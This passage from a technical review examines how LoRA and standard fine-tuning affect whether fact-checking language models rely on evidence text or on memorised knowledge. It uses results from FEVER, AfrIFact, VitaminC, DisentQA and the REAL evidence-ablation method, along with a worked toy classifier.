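The fine-tuned versions had no examples in their prompts, so it is unclear whether adding examples would have let them outperform the untrained model. It is also unclear why thousands of training examples helped less than three examples in the prompt. The cause could be the training settings or a mismatch between the formats of the training data and the test prompts. A developer with a few examples and room in the prompt should at least try them before fine-tuning. The examples make every prompt longer, because each includes a document.

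### Could an empty evidence field give away the label?

The marked prompt has a space for the evidence sentences. If annotators marked sentences only for claims that a document supports or refutes, this space would be empty for every NEI claim. A model could then learn to answer NEI whenever the space is empty, without using the rest of the prompt.

Azime and colleagues don't make this clear when they describe how they built the dataset. For the health part, they say annotators marked sentences to support or refute claims, but they don't mention any marked sentences for the unrelated claims. For the culture and news part, they say every claim, including the NEI claims, came with annotated evidence sentences.

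The fine-tuning results fit this description. The gain from marking was large on health claims, where the space may have been empty, and close to zero on culture and news, where it apparently wasn't. About a third of the health claims are NEI. If an empty space changed two in five of the model's verdicts on these claims from wrong to right, that would explain the whole 12.8-point gain.

Other results are harder to explain. Marking also helped several models on culture and news without training. On the English claims in that part, it raised Gemma-3-27B's accuracy from 67.10% to 98.70%, and AfriqueQwen-14B's with three examples from 86.90% to 99.90%. Human annotators disagreed on some of these labels, with kappa values between 0.72 and 0.84, so a score of 99.9% suggests that something in the prompt may have given the answer away. But GPT-5.2 scored 97.54% on the same claims without marking,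 so they may just be easy.

The empty space in NEI claims can't explain the whole effect of marking. According to Azime and colleagues, marking also made the models less likely to confuse SUPPORTS with REFUTES, and claims with either label have evidence sentences. Reporting the gain for those claims separately would show how much of it doesn't depend on the empty space. In future tests, the researchers could fill the space for NEI claims with sentences from the document that don't settle the claim. Thorne and colleagues did something similar for FEVER, using sentences from a related page.

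### Training with and without search results

Other researchers have compared fine-tuning on claims alone with fine-tuning on claims and evidence. This tests what the evidence adds, although it compares two separately trained models. Cheung and Lam made an early attempt in 2023 with LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models. They used LoRA to train one version on claims alone and another on claims with passages from a Google search. The table gives F1 scores on two sets of claims that human fact-checkers had judged, RAWFC (three possible verdicts) and LIAR (six).

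| Version of LLaMA-7B | RAWFC | LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.264 | 0.122 |
| Trained on claims alone | 0.538 | 0.300 |
| Trained on claims and search results | 0.557 | 0.304 |

Training on claims alone accounts for 94% of the total improvement on RAWFC and 97% on LIAR, although Cheung and Lam present their results as showing the value of external evidence. The RAWFC test set has only 200 claims, so the 0.019 that the search results added there could easily be due to chance.

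The large improvement from claims alone can't come from better reading of evidence, because the model was given none. Training on claims about other events is unlikely to have taught it whether the test claims were true. The model may have learned how to use the labels, which topics and phrasings tend to go with each label, or how to apply what it already knew. The untrained model's average recall on RAWFC was 0.326, about what a model gets by guessing among three labels. Like AfriqueQwen-14B, it started so low that almost any training would have looked successful.

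The version trained with search results may have used them, even though its score differed little from that of the claim-only version. The claim-only version had only the wording of the claim to use, while the other also had the passages and could perhaps have reached a similar score by using them. Testing the version trained with search results without the passages would show how much its score depended on them.

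### Seven verdicts in 25 languages

Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, in *When Scale Meets Diversity* (2025), made the same comparison with newer models on X-Fact. Each claim in X-Fact has one of seven labels, from "true" through several degrees of partial truth to "false" and "other", and comes with up to five search snippets. They used LoRA to train each model once on claims alone and once on claims with the snippets. Some test claims came from fact-checking sites not in the training data, and others were in new languages.

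Each cell below gives the score for claims alone, then for claims with evidence. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every claim gets one label, so common labels count for more than they do in macro-F1.

| Model and test set | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, main test | 16.9 → 15.9 | 29.6 → 39.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, new sites | 11.1 → 15.1 | 31.3 → 47.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, new languages | 11.7 → 15.4 | 24.5 → 35.8 |
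| Mistral Nemo 12B, main test | 10.3 → 14.6 | 20.2 → 31.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, new sites | 9.6 → 12.1 | 27.1 → 34.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, new languages | 8.2 → 12.9 | 15.6 → 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, main test | 15.5 → 14.3 | 30.5 → 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new sites | 13.5 → 11.2 | 33.2 → 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new languages | 12.1 → 9.6 | 29.4 → 17.5 |

Shcharbakova and colleagues conclude that large language models have systematic difficulty using evidence, and they write that Qwen did better without it on every test set. In their figures, Qwen did better without evidence only on macro-F1 on the main test. Evidence raised Qwen's other five scores and all six of Mistral's, but lowered all six for Llama, the third model.

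Even the gains are hard to interpret, because the models did badly under both conditions. In the training data, 39.4% of the claims are labelled "false". If the test claims have a similar mix of labels, a model that always answered "false" would be about as accurate as Qwen was with evidence on the main test (39.5%). Qwen's macro-F1 was 15.9, compared with about 8 for such a model, so it sometimes identified the rarer labels correctly. But some of the improvement with evidence may have come from Qwen giving the most common answer more often.

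XLM-R, a much smaller model with 270 million parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 57.7 on the main test after full fine-tuning with evidence. It still scored 51.4 when Shcharbakova and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained only the final layer, which chooses the label. They suggest that XLM-R has an advantage because it reads a text in both directions, whereas the larger models read only from left to right. But a gap of more than 30 points between a mostly frozen small model and three much larger ones could also mean that something went wrong in training the larger models or reading their answers. The researchers mention possible parsing problems, and they caution that the small differences they found don't prove that the models can't use evidence.

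### A validation score that collapsed on the test

A fine-tuned model can also appear to use evidence well on claims similar to its training data and then fail on others. Anik and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify claims involving numbers and dates as True, False or Conflicting. The evidence was either a full document retrieved by keyword search or the three sentences that best matched the claim. They reported macro-F1 on a tenth of their 15,514 claims, which they had set aside for validation, and on the separate test set of a public competition.

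| Set-up | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, three sentences | 0.453 | 0.41 |
| Untrained, full document | 0.609 | 0.40 |
| LoRA, three sentences | 0.642 | 0.43 |
| LoRA, full document | 0.945 | 0.42 |

The 0.945 figure is probably a mistake, because the three label scores Anik and colleagues report for this set-up (0.899, 0.930 and 0.823) average 0.884. This average is still more than twice the test score.

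They suggest that the model overfitted, or that the test evidence differed in structure and style. The untrained model's results partly support the second explanation, because it couldn't have overfitted and its score with full documents still fell from 0.609 to 0.40. But the fine-tuned model's score fell more than twice as much, so the difference between the two sets of claims doesn't explain its whole drop.

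The choice of validation claims may explain some of the rest. If two claims about the same story share a retrieved document, a random split can put one in the training data and the other in the validation data. The model could then recognize the document and repeat the verdict it learned with it. This would also fit the much lower validation score with three sentences, which give the model less to recognize. Anik and colleagues did not test the model on claims alone or with documents swapped between claims. Either test would help show whether the model was reading the documents or only recognizing them.

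On the test set, LoRA with three sentences of evidence scored 0.43, and the untrained model scored 0.41. LoRA with full documents scored higher than the untrained model on Conflicting claims (0.32 against 0.03) but lower on True claims (0.23 against 0.43). Training therefore changed which verdicts the model favored much more than it changed the overall score.

### Training on evidence that the model wrote

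In *Entailed Opinion Matters*, Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025) raised scores on RAWFC far above those of LoRA on ordinary evidence. They first trained five models of different families with LoRA on claims and the dataset's evidence sentences. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, with Qwen scoring highest. The scores were sensitive to training details. Switching to LoRA+, which trains B faster than A, lowered Mistral's score from 0.65 to 0.55 and raised Falcon's from 0.54 to 0.63.

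In their own method, a language model sorts the evidence sentences into those that support the claim and those that refute it, then writes one justification for each side. The researchers then train a model on the claim and the two justifications instead of the original sentences. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, reached 0.88 with justifications that Llama wrote.

This large improvement may not reflect better use of evidence. When a claim had no supporting or no refuting sentences, Llama wrote the missing justification from its own knowledge, and RoBERTa received it as evidence. The RAWFC claims come from Snopes, a well-known website whose fact-checks may have been in Llama's training data. If they were, a justification written from memory could contain the published verdict or the facts behind it.

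Scores fell sharply when Kumar and colleagues trained RoBERTa without the supporting justifications, so the model did use them. But this doesn't show whether their content came from the evidence sentences or from Llama's memory. An experimenter could find out by leaving a justification blank whenever there were no sentences to base it on, or by having Llama write both justifications from the claim alone. If RoBERTa scored almost as well with these claim-only justifications, most of the improvement would be due to Llama's memory.

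## Why fine-tuning can raise accuracy and weaken reliance on the text

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on FEVER claims and their evidence, training it to return a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify the verdict. As is standard in fine-tuning, every example contains the evidence, so the model is not trained on what to answer when the evidence is missing.

After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on new FEVER claims rose from 83.08% to 96.18%, while its immediate sensitivity fell from 43.79% to 10.75%. Immediate sensitivity is the share of accuracy lost when a program deletes the sentences the model cited. So the fine-tuned model still gave the original label for about 85.8% of the claims after the deletion.

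The model was trained only on FEVER, but the same thing happened on the other three datasets. Each cell gives the figure before training, then the figure after, and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | Original label after one deletion | Original label after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.08 → 96.18 | 43.79 → 10.75 | 46.7% → 85.8% | 26.7% → 85.6% |
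| SciFact | 82.66 → 90.04 | 47.72 → 9.77 | 43.2% → 81.2% | 5.6% → 76.2% |
| ClimateFEVER | 69.35 → 84.45 | 37.14 → 3.92 | 43.6% → 81.1% | 18.8% → 77.6% |
| Check-COVID | 83.05 → 87.91 | 44.72 → 9.24 | 45.9% → 79.8% | 6.0% → 71.9% |

On FEVER, the model also cited more of the gold evidence sentences (85.10%, up from 69.40%), but its verdicts depended less on whether those sentences were present.

On SciFact and ClimateFEVER, the model cited fewer of the gold sentences than before (42.77% and 32.89%), so the first deletion left most of the evidence in place. But the remaining evidence explains little of the low sensitivity. Deng and colleagues trained another version on fuller evidence annotations, and it found 75.27% and 63.70% of the gold sentences, but its sensitivity was still only 14.35 and 7.68.

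They conclude that standard fine-tuning lets a model keep its verdicts by drawing on memory. The training data gives good reason to expect this, but their figures also fit another explanation.

### Two routes to the same verdict

A toy classifier shows what the training data reward. Let t be 1 if the text supports the claim and −1 if it refutes it. Let m be the same for the model's memory, or 0 if the model remembers nothing relevant. The classifier has one weight for each source and computes

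z = w_t·t + w_m·m

It gives SUPPORTS the probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and REFUTES the rest. The correct verdict y is 1 or −1. After each example, training changes the weights by

Δw_t = η(1 − p)·y·t and Δw_m = η(1 − p)·y·m

where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct verdict and η is the learning rate. Suppose that η = 1, w_t = 1 and w_m = 0.5.

One example is the claim that Queen formed in London, paired with an accurate document. The text and memory both support the claim, so t, m and y are all 1. The classifier gives the correct verdict a probability of σ(1.5), or 0.82, and both weights grow by 0.18.

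If the document instead says that the band formed in Stockholm, the correct verdict is REFUTES, so t = −1, m = 1 and y = −1. The classifier gives REFUTES a probability of σ(0.5), or 0.62. The text weight grows by 0.38 and the memory weight shrinks by 0.38.

The table shows the effect of one training step from the same starting point, including a third case where the model has no stored information about the claim.

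| Training example | w_t | w_m | Probability of following the text in a conflict | Probability of memory's verdict with no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | 0.50 | 62% | 62% |
| Text and memory agree | 1.18 | 0.68 | 62% | 66% |
| Text and memory conflict | 1.38 | 0.12 | 78% | 53% |
| Only the text has the answer | 1.27 | 0.50 | 68% | 62% |

The example in which the text and memory agree rewards reliance on both equally, so it doesn't teach the classifier to prefer the text. It also makes the classifier more confident when the text is missing. Only the example in which they conflict lowers the weight on memory.

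Training on examples where memory and the text agree can make the classifier less likely to follow the text when they conflict, if memory gives the stronger signal. With m = 2 for a famous fact and t still 1, one agreeing example lowers the probability of following the text in a conflict from 50% to 41%, because the memory weight grows twice as fast as the text weight.

Because FEVER's claims are about well-known subjects, the text and the model's memory probably agree on most of the training examples. Deng and colleagues' model also had to output sentence numbers, which it couldn't recall from memory. Standard fine-tuning therefore rewarded reading the document, but a model could learn to cite well and still take its verdict from memory.

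### Reliance that rises and then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked this process during instruction tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three general sets of instructions and answers (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat). Every 50 training steps, they tested whether the model followed a prompt that contradicted what it had learned earlier.

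One such test used 400 questions about invented events. In one passage, an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. A model that names Herat as the capital has followed the passage. Another test used altered biographies of 500 real people. A third told the model to finish a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "absence makes the heart grow".

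During training on TULU, Llama 2's accuracy on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. On the sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Its average accuracy across the conflict tests rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Meanwhile, its average performance on four standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and reasoning kept improving, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline.

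The fall began well before the end of the first pass through the data, so it wasn't ordinary overfitting. An explicit instruction to answer only from the context didn't prevent it. Goyal and colleagues used LoRA for most runs but saw the same pattern with full fine-tuning.

They then removed different parts of Alpaca to find out which examples caused the fall:

- *Related facts.* About 5% of the examples named a country or its capital. Removing them didn't stop the fall on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't simply memorizing those facts during the tuning.
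- *Examples with no context.* About 70% of the examples had no accompanying text. Training on the other 30% still produced the fall. So did training on SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage always contains the answer word for word.
- *Examples that the model could answer without the context.* The researchers removed the quarter of the examples whose answers the model found least surprising when it couldn't see the context. Reliance on the context then barely fell.

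The last result is consistent with the toy classifier. If the context says that Lionel Messi plays for Argentina, a model that has already learned this can get the answer from the context or from memory. Less training data can't explain the result, because the fall persisted in the second test, when the researchers removed a much larger share of the examples.

Their theory explains why reliance rises first. They analyse a one-layer network that reads a context word, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". Leaving out a term for the relation, the score of a possible answer a is

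score(a) = α_c·v_c(a) + α_s·v_s(a)

Here α_c and α_s are the shares of attention that go to the context and the subject, and v_c(a) and v_s(a) measure how strongly each points to a. In some training examples, only the context points to the answer. In others, the network has already learned the fact, and the subject points to the answer more strongly than the context does.

The network initially makes its largest errors on the examples that need the context, so these examples dominate the first update and move attention towards the context. The errors on them then shrink, so the other examples dominate the next update and move attention back to the subject. Adding examples that only require the model to recall a fact strengthens this shift back to the subject.

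The proof covers two updates and depends on simplifying assumptions, including a suitable learning rate and at least as many examples of the first kind as of the second. It shows that ordinary training can make attention to the context rise and then fall, but not that it does so in a network with dozens of layers. In Llama 2, average attention to the context did rise and fall during training on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

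When the network can also change what it stores about a subject, it starts to memorize the answers in its training data. It can then answer some examples without the context it needed at first. Deng and colleagues trained their model on two passes through FEVER, so during the second pass it may have remembered some verdicts from the first.

Goyal and colleagues' remedies only partly worked. They added passages with false answers to the Alpaca training data, equal to 10% of its size, and the model followed altered biographies more often. But it did no better on the sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD, whose passages are true, dropped from 76% to 62%. Adding such passages to TULU, equal to only 1% of its size, had little effect. Training only the matrices that control where attention goes helped with the invented events but not with the biographies or sayings, and it could lower scores on the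 standard tests.

Although the model followed the context less often after the peak, on the averages for Llama 2 and TULU it still did so slightly more often at the end (35%) than before tuning (30%). Comparing only the first and last versions could therefore show a gain, a loss or no change, depending on when training stopped.

This may be one reason comparisons of finished models disagree. Pandere and colleagues found that three tuned models followed short falsehoods less often than their base versions. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), most tuned models also followed contradictory prompts no more often than their base versions, but the tuned Qwen3-8B did so 18.1% more. Deng and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama, so it may have been past its peak before they trained it.

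### Training that increases reliance on the text

In other experiments, training with a text made models depend on it more. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The training questions came from harder exam sets in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question was paired with eight documents, and either none, four or all eight were from the question's own field, depending on the run.

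The models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse with no documents, and documents that supported a wrong answer misled them more often. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model has less need to store information in its weights if it can find it in the prompt.

These results seem to contradict those of Deng and colleagues, but the training questions probably differed in how often the model could answer them from memory. A small model can't answer many specialist exam questions from memory, so the documents often supply information it lacks. This corresponds to the last row of the toy table, where only the weight on the text grows. FEVER's claims about famous people and places are closer to the row in which text and memory agree.

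Uzunoglu and colleagues compared training with relevant documents to training with irrelevant ones, while Deng and colleagues compared a model before and after training. A model could rely less on the text after either kind of training that Uzunoglu and colleagues tested, with a smaller drop when the documents were relevant.

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training with relevant text. One version of each model was trained to answer instructions directly. The other was trained with relevant passages before each answer but scored only on the answer, so training did not reward memorizing the passages. The table gives accuracy on questions where a passage conflicts with common knowledge.

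| Model | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The models that trained with passages also gradually lost some of their earlier knowledge. When training scored them on the passages as well as the answers, they recalled more of that knowledge but used the text less well. The effect of training therefore depends on which words it scores, as well as which words the prompt contains. Deng and colleagues also scored only the model's answer, so scoring the passages can't explain why their model became less sensitive.

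The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how often the training examples require the model to use the text it is given. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models became worse at extracting information from the user's text when the prompt used the usual chat format. An earlier version, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), reports that few examples in three common tuning datasets depended on the user's text. Marking those examples during training improved performance on tasks that depend on such text.

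A developer can't predict whether fine-tuning will make a model rely more or less on the text just from knowing that the training data includes evidence. The share of training claims that the model can already judge from memory is probably a better predictor. The developer could estimate this share by testing the model on the claims without the evidence before fine-tuning.

### Did the model lose the option to abstain?

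The other explanation for Deng and colleagues' result is their training data, which could have produced it without any shift towards memory. They left out all claims labelled NEI because finding documents for them would have required a separate search step. The correct verdict during training was therefore always SUPPORTS or REFUTES, and the model may have stopped using NEI because it was never the right answer.

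Suppose that each verdict's score includes a constant b, which doesn't depend on the claim or the text. Whenever the correct verdict is SUPPORTS or REFUTES, training changes the constant for NEI by

Δb_NEI = −η·p_NEI

where p_NEI is the probability that the model gave to NEI. If that probability is 0.2 and η = 1, the constant falls by 0.2. No example in the training data raises it again.

If a model stopped answering "not enough information" (NEI), both main scores would change in the directions Deng and colleagues observed. It would score higher with the full document, where abstaining is always an error, and it would keep giving definite verdicts after the deletions.

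The result on ClimateFEVER fits this explanation well. Although the model was trained only on FEVER, its accuracy rose more on ClimateFEVER (15.1 points) than on FEVER (13.1 points). It would be surprising if this training had taught it more about reading climate evidence than about reading FEVER evidence. A simpler explanation is that it stopped abstaining on climate claims.

The high accuracy after the deletions doesn't rule this out. Llama's 85.8% on FEVER is too high for random guessing between two verdicts, which would be right about half the time. But RoBERTa, a much smaller model, had reached 79.1% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims after training on the claims alone, and Llama could plausibly do somewhat better using the wording of the claims and what it remembered. On ClimateFEVER, always answering SUPPORTS would score about 72%, not far below the 77.6% that remained after four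 deletions.

On this account, the model may have followed the evidence whenever it had any, and used memory, wording or a default answer only when the deletions left it with none. This would still be a serious fault in a fact-checker, because users would see a confident verdict based on no evidence. But the remedy would be to teach the model to abstain, which is easier than changing which source it relies on when sources conflict.

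Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers, can also make a rarely used answer rarer. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained tiny language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and the model should switch to a hammer after the key fails twice. When the models had seen such a switch in at most 1 of 232 comparable decisions, none of 90 runs learned to make it. The training cut the small probability that the models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

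Solving a puzzle is very different from checking a claim, but the result suggests a risk for developers who use this method. If training rarely rewards NEI, a model that rarely gives that verdict may stop giving it.

The main control would be to train a second model on all three verdicts, including ordinary NEI claims paired with documents that don't settle them, without deleting any evidence. If this model switched to NEI when the evidence was removed, the lack of NEI examples would explain most of the original result. If it kept its verdicts, the case for memory would be much stronger. Deng and colleagues don't report this control.

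If the documents for the NEI claims were about the wrong subject, the model could learn to abstain only when the claim and the document were about different subjects. It might then keep its verdict on the Queen claim after sentence 1 is deleted, because the rest of the document is still about Queen. An experimenter could avoid this by pairing each NEI claim with the page about its own subject.

Three other tests would need no new training.

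| Test | Expected result if the model only lost NEI | Expected result if it relies more on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Count what the changed verdicts became after the deletions | Nearly all became the opposite verdict | Some became NEI |
| Make the untrained model choose SUPPORTS or REFUTES after the deletions | Its accuracy is close to the trained model's | Its accuracy is clearly lower |
| Rewrite the evidence to support the opposite verdict | The trained model follows it as often as the untrained one | The trained model follows it less often |

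Deng and colleagues could run the first test just by counting answers they already have. They report how often several models switched between SUPPORTS and REFUTES, but they don't give this figure for the model with standard fine-tuning. The second test isn't decisive, because fine-tuning also teaches a model which wording in FEVER gives away the answer, and this could raise the trained model's accuracy without help from memory. The third is the best test of how the model treats evidence that is present, because NEI is never the correct answer.

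Both explanations could be partly right. Standard fine-tuning on FEVER does not reward abstaining and does little to reward favoring the text, so it may have weakened both tendencies.

### How this fits with AfrIFact

Azime and colleagues concluded that low-rank fine-tuning teaches models to use evidence, while Deng and colleagues found that it made verdicts less dependent on evidence. These results are compatible because the first is about how much it helps to point out the relevant sentences, and the second is about what happens when those sentences are deleted.

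A single model could show both effects. It might judge a claim more easily when the evidence stands out, yet give the same verdict when the evidence is removed. Deng and colleagues' model did something similar on FEVER, citing the gold sentences more often but depending on them less.

The training data also differed in ways that should affect reliance on the text. *AfrIFact* includes all three verdicts, so training on it encouraged the model to keep using NEI. Many of its claims about local culture and news are also unlikely to be in a model's memory, so reading the text is more useful for checking them. For both reasons, one would expect the fine-tuned *AfrIFact* model to withdraw its verdicts more readily than Deng and colleagues' model when the evidence is missing.

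Running the deletion test on that model would check this, but only with the prompt that doesn't mark the evidence separately. If the prompt does mark it, the model might pass just by answering NEI whenever the evidence section is empty.

The reverse test, marking the gold evidence for Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned model, would be much less informative. That model already judged 96.18% of the FEVER claims correctly, so marking the evidence could raise its accuracy by at most 3.82 points, regardless of how much it relied on the text.

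## Training on removed, altered and contrasting evidence

When a model has already memorized the facts behind most of its training claims, standard fine-tuning rewards it for relying on memory, because memory and the evidence usually lead to the same verdict. Training can remove this reward by pairing the same claim with different evidence. For example, the claim that Queen formed in London can appear once with an accurate document, where the correct verdict is SUPPORTS, and once with a document that names Stockholm instead, where the correct verdict is REFUTES. A model that judges from memory or from the claim's wording gives the same verdict both times, so it gets one of them wrong.

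In the toy classifier, training on the accurate document alone raised the text and memory weights by the same amount, to 1.18 and 0.68. Adding the Stockholm document to the training data raised the text weight to 1.56 and lowered the memory weight to 0.30.

Deleting the sentence about the band's origin also makes the verdict from memory wrong, because the correct verdict becomes NEI. But deletion teaches a model when to withhold a verdict, while alteration teaches it to follow the evidence, and a model could learn either without the other.

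### Pairs from Wikipedia's revisions

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) applied this idea to fact verification with a dataset called VitaminC. Annotators examined 304,671 edited Wikipedia sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, they tried to write one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse is true. For example, one edit changed the figure for total Toyota Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the old sentence refutes the claim that the Prius sold more than 5 million units and the new one supports it. The dataset has nearly 489,000 pairs of claims and evidence, including pairs that annotators made by editing FEVER's evidence.

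The researchers trained ALBERT, a small variant of BERT, on FEVER alone and on FEVER combined with other data. One of the additions was MNLI, a general dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training data | FEVER accuracy | Verdict changes with contrasting evidence | Accuracy on adversarial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.07% | 55.53% | 62.01% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 95.62% | 61.90% | 63.97% |
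| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.24% | 85.89% | 68.80% |

Training on VitaminC made the verdicts far more responsive to the evidence and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than one point. Training on MNLI had a much smaller effect, so extra training data doesn't explain the change. Some of the benefit carried over to a different kind of claim, the adversarial claims that competitors wrote to fool models trained on FEVER. ALBERT probably stores few facts, so the training may have reduced its reliance on the claims' wording more than its reliance on stored facts.

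### Altered and irrelevant passages in question answering

*DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) trained the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on both altered and missing evidence. One training question asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The correct answer was "Ukraine" with the original passage, "Brazil" with an altered passage, and "unanswerable" with an empty or unrelated passage. Each row below shows training with different examples added to the original ones.

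| Training passages | Accuracy, original passages | Accuracy, altered passages | Abstains on unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.34% | 66.81% | not tested |
| Original and altered | 80.73% | 79.63% | not tested |
| Original, empty and unrelated | 80.81% | 69.30% | 27.69% |
| All four kinds | 78.32% | 84.98% | 99.34% |

Training the model to abstain hardly improved its use of altered passages, and the model didn't learn to abstain reliably. It always abstained when the passage was empty but usually answered when the passage was unrelated, although its training included 85,540 examples of each kind. Adding altered passages to the training fixed this, probably because the model then had to check the content of each passage.

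Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, wanted a different response to irrelevant text. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to follow a relevant passage even if it is false, but to answer from memory if the passage doesn't answer the question. For irrelevant and empty passages, the target was therefore the answer the model had given from memory before the training. This suits a general assistant but not a fact-checker that has to answer NEI when the evidence is missing.

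The largest model the researchers trained, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, followed false passages 24 times as often as a version with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from the altered passages, but the ordinary training data was also at fault, because many examples paired a correct answer with a passage that didn't establish it. Such examples reward a model for ignoring the passage. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM trained on this data followed false passages 15% of the time. Without any altered passages, that rose to 33% when the researchers filtered the examples more strictly, and to 52% when they also left out the dataset with the least reliable passages. Developers can apply this to claim verification by removing training examples whose evidence doesn't justify the label.

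### REAL: every claim with and without its evidence

Deng and colleagues applied the idea to the deletion problem that they had found in standard fine-tuning. Their method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), uses each FEVER claim twice. One example has the full document S, and the target is the correct verdict l\* with the numbers of the evidence sentences E\*. In the other, a program has deleted those sentences, and the target is NEI with no citation. For a claim c, training minimizes

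L = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S without E\*)

The first term is the loss from standard fine-tuning. The second grows when the model keeps a verdict after the evidence for it is deleted. Suppose a model gives the correct output a probability of 0.9 with the full document but gives NEI only 0.1 after the deletion. The standard loss is only 0.11, so standard fine-tuning would change the model little. REAL adds 2.30 to the loss for the unjustified verdict.

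FEVER's annotators left some evidence unmarked, and leaving it in the shortened documents would teach the model to abstain when it shouldn't. To find this evidence, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B search each document separately, then added the sentences that at least two of them chose to the marked evidence.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the same LoRA settings as in standard fine-tuning (rank 16, α = 32), applied to the attention matrices. The learning rate was 0.0001, the batch size was 32 and the dropout rate was 0.05, so training randomly switched off 5% of the inputs to the added matrices at each step. They also applied REAL to Qwen 2.5 7B. Each cell below gives accuracy with the full document, then immediate sensitivity.

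| Dataset | Llama, standard fine-tuning | Llama, REAL | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18 / 10.75 | 95.66 / 99.06 | 81.94 / 59.95 | 95.23 / 99.04 |
| SciFact | 90.04 / 9.77 | 89.39 / 92.19 | 76.84 / 62.46 | 89.52 / 86.71 |
| ClimateFEVER | 84.45 / 3.92 | 74.86 / 95.58 | 63.29 / 55.40 | 78.83 / 94.97 |
| Check-COVID | 87.91 / 9.24 | 88.90 / 92.64 | 83.94 / 53.13 | 90.49 / 90.14 |

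On FEVER, the Llama model trained with REAL kept the original label for only 0.9% of claims after one deletion, compared with 85.8% after standard fine-tuning, and lost half a point of accuracy. The training used only FEVER, so the high sensitivity on the other datasets shows that the tendency to abstain carries over to new subjects. Nearly all the changed verdicts became NEI (not enough information), since at most 0.57% of cases switched directly between SUPPORTS and REFUTES.

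REAL's main drawback appeared on ClimateFEVER, where its accuracy was 9.6 points below that of standard fine-tuning, a difference of about 87 of the 907 claims. Deng and colleagues also trained versions with only one of REAL's two components, which helps identify the cause.

| Version of Llama on ClimateFEVER | Accuracy | Gold sentences cited | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 84.45% | 32.89% | 3.92 |
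| Added evidence only | 84.79% | 63.70% | 7.68 |
| Deleted evidence only | 77.40% | 29.49% | 93.30 |
| Both (REAL) | 74.86% | 62.56% | 95.58 |

The examples with deleted evidence account for nearly all of the sensitivity and for the loss of accuracy. The sentences added by the vote made the model cite more of the gold evidence, but didn't help it choose the right label on this dataset. On FEVER, the added sentences raised accuracy from 94.28% to 95.66%.

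The model probably lost accuracy on ClimateFEVER because it answered NEI too often when given the full document. Half of its training examples had NEI as the answer, and ClimateFEVER's evidence consists of separate sentences that may settle a claim only in combination. Some of these NEI answers may be reasonable, since ClimateFEVER's annotators often disagreed about the evidence, but they all count as errors. Counting how many of the new errors were NEI answers, and having people check a sample of them, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from real mistakes.

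### What deletion can and can't teach

REAL's training is almost the same as its test. In training, a program deletes the evidence annotators or other models marked, and in the test, it deletes the evidence the model cites. On FEVER, the trained model cites 85.89% of the gold sentences, so the two deletions mostly remove the same text. A high score shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the model now bases its verdicts on what the text says.

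A model could still score well by checking only whether the document contains a sentence that addresses the claim, then taking its verdict from memory. REAL's loss doesn't discourage this, because the evidence is accurate whenever it is present, so memory gives the right verdict as well as the text does. Deng and colleagues didn't test the trained models on altered evidence. The T5 results make this a real concern, since training on empty or unrelated passages raised accuracy on altered ones by only 2.5 points. That result may not carry over to REAL, whose shortened documents stay on the subject of the claim.

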